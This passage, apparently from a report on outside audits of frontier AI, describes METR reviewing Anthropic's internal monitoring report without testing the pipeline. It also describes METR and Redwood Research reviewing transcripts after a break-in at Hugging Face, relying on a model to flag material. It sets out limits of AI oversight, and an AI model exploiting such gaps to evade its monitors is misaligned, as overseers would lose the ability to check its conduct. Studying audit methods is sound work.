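Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its monitoring without testing the pipeline. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

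Reviewing the transcripts themselves takes far more work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that their visit grew from two planned days to six and that the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing fees. The outside inspectors also needed a model to review the material, so their findings depended partly on what it flagged.
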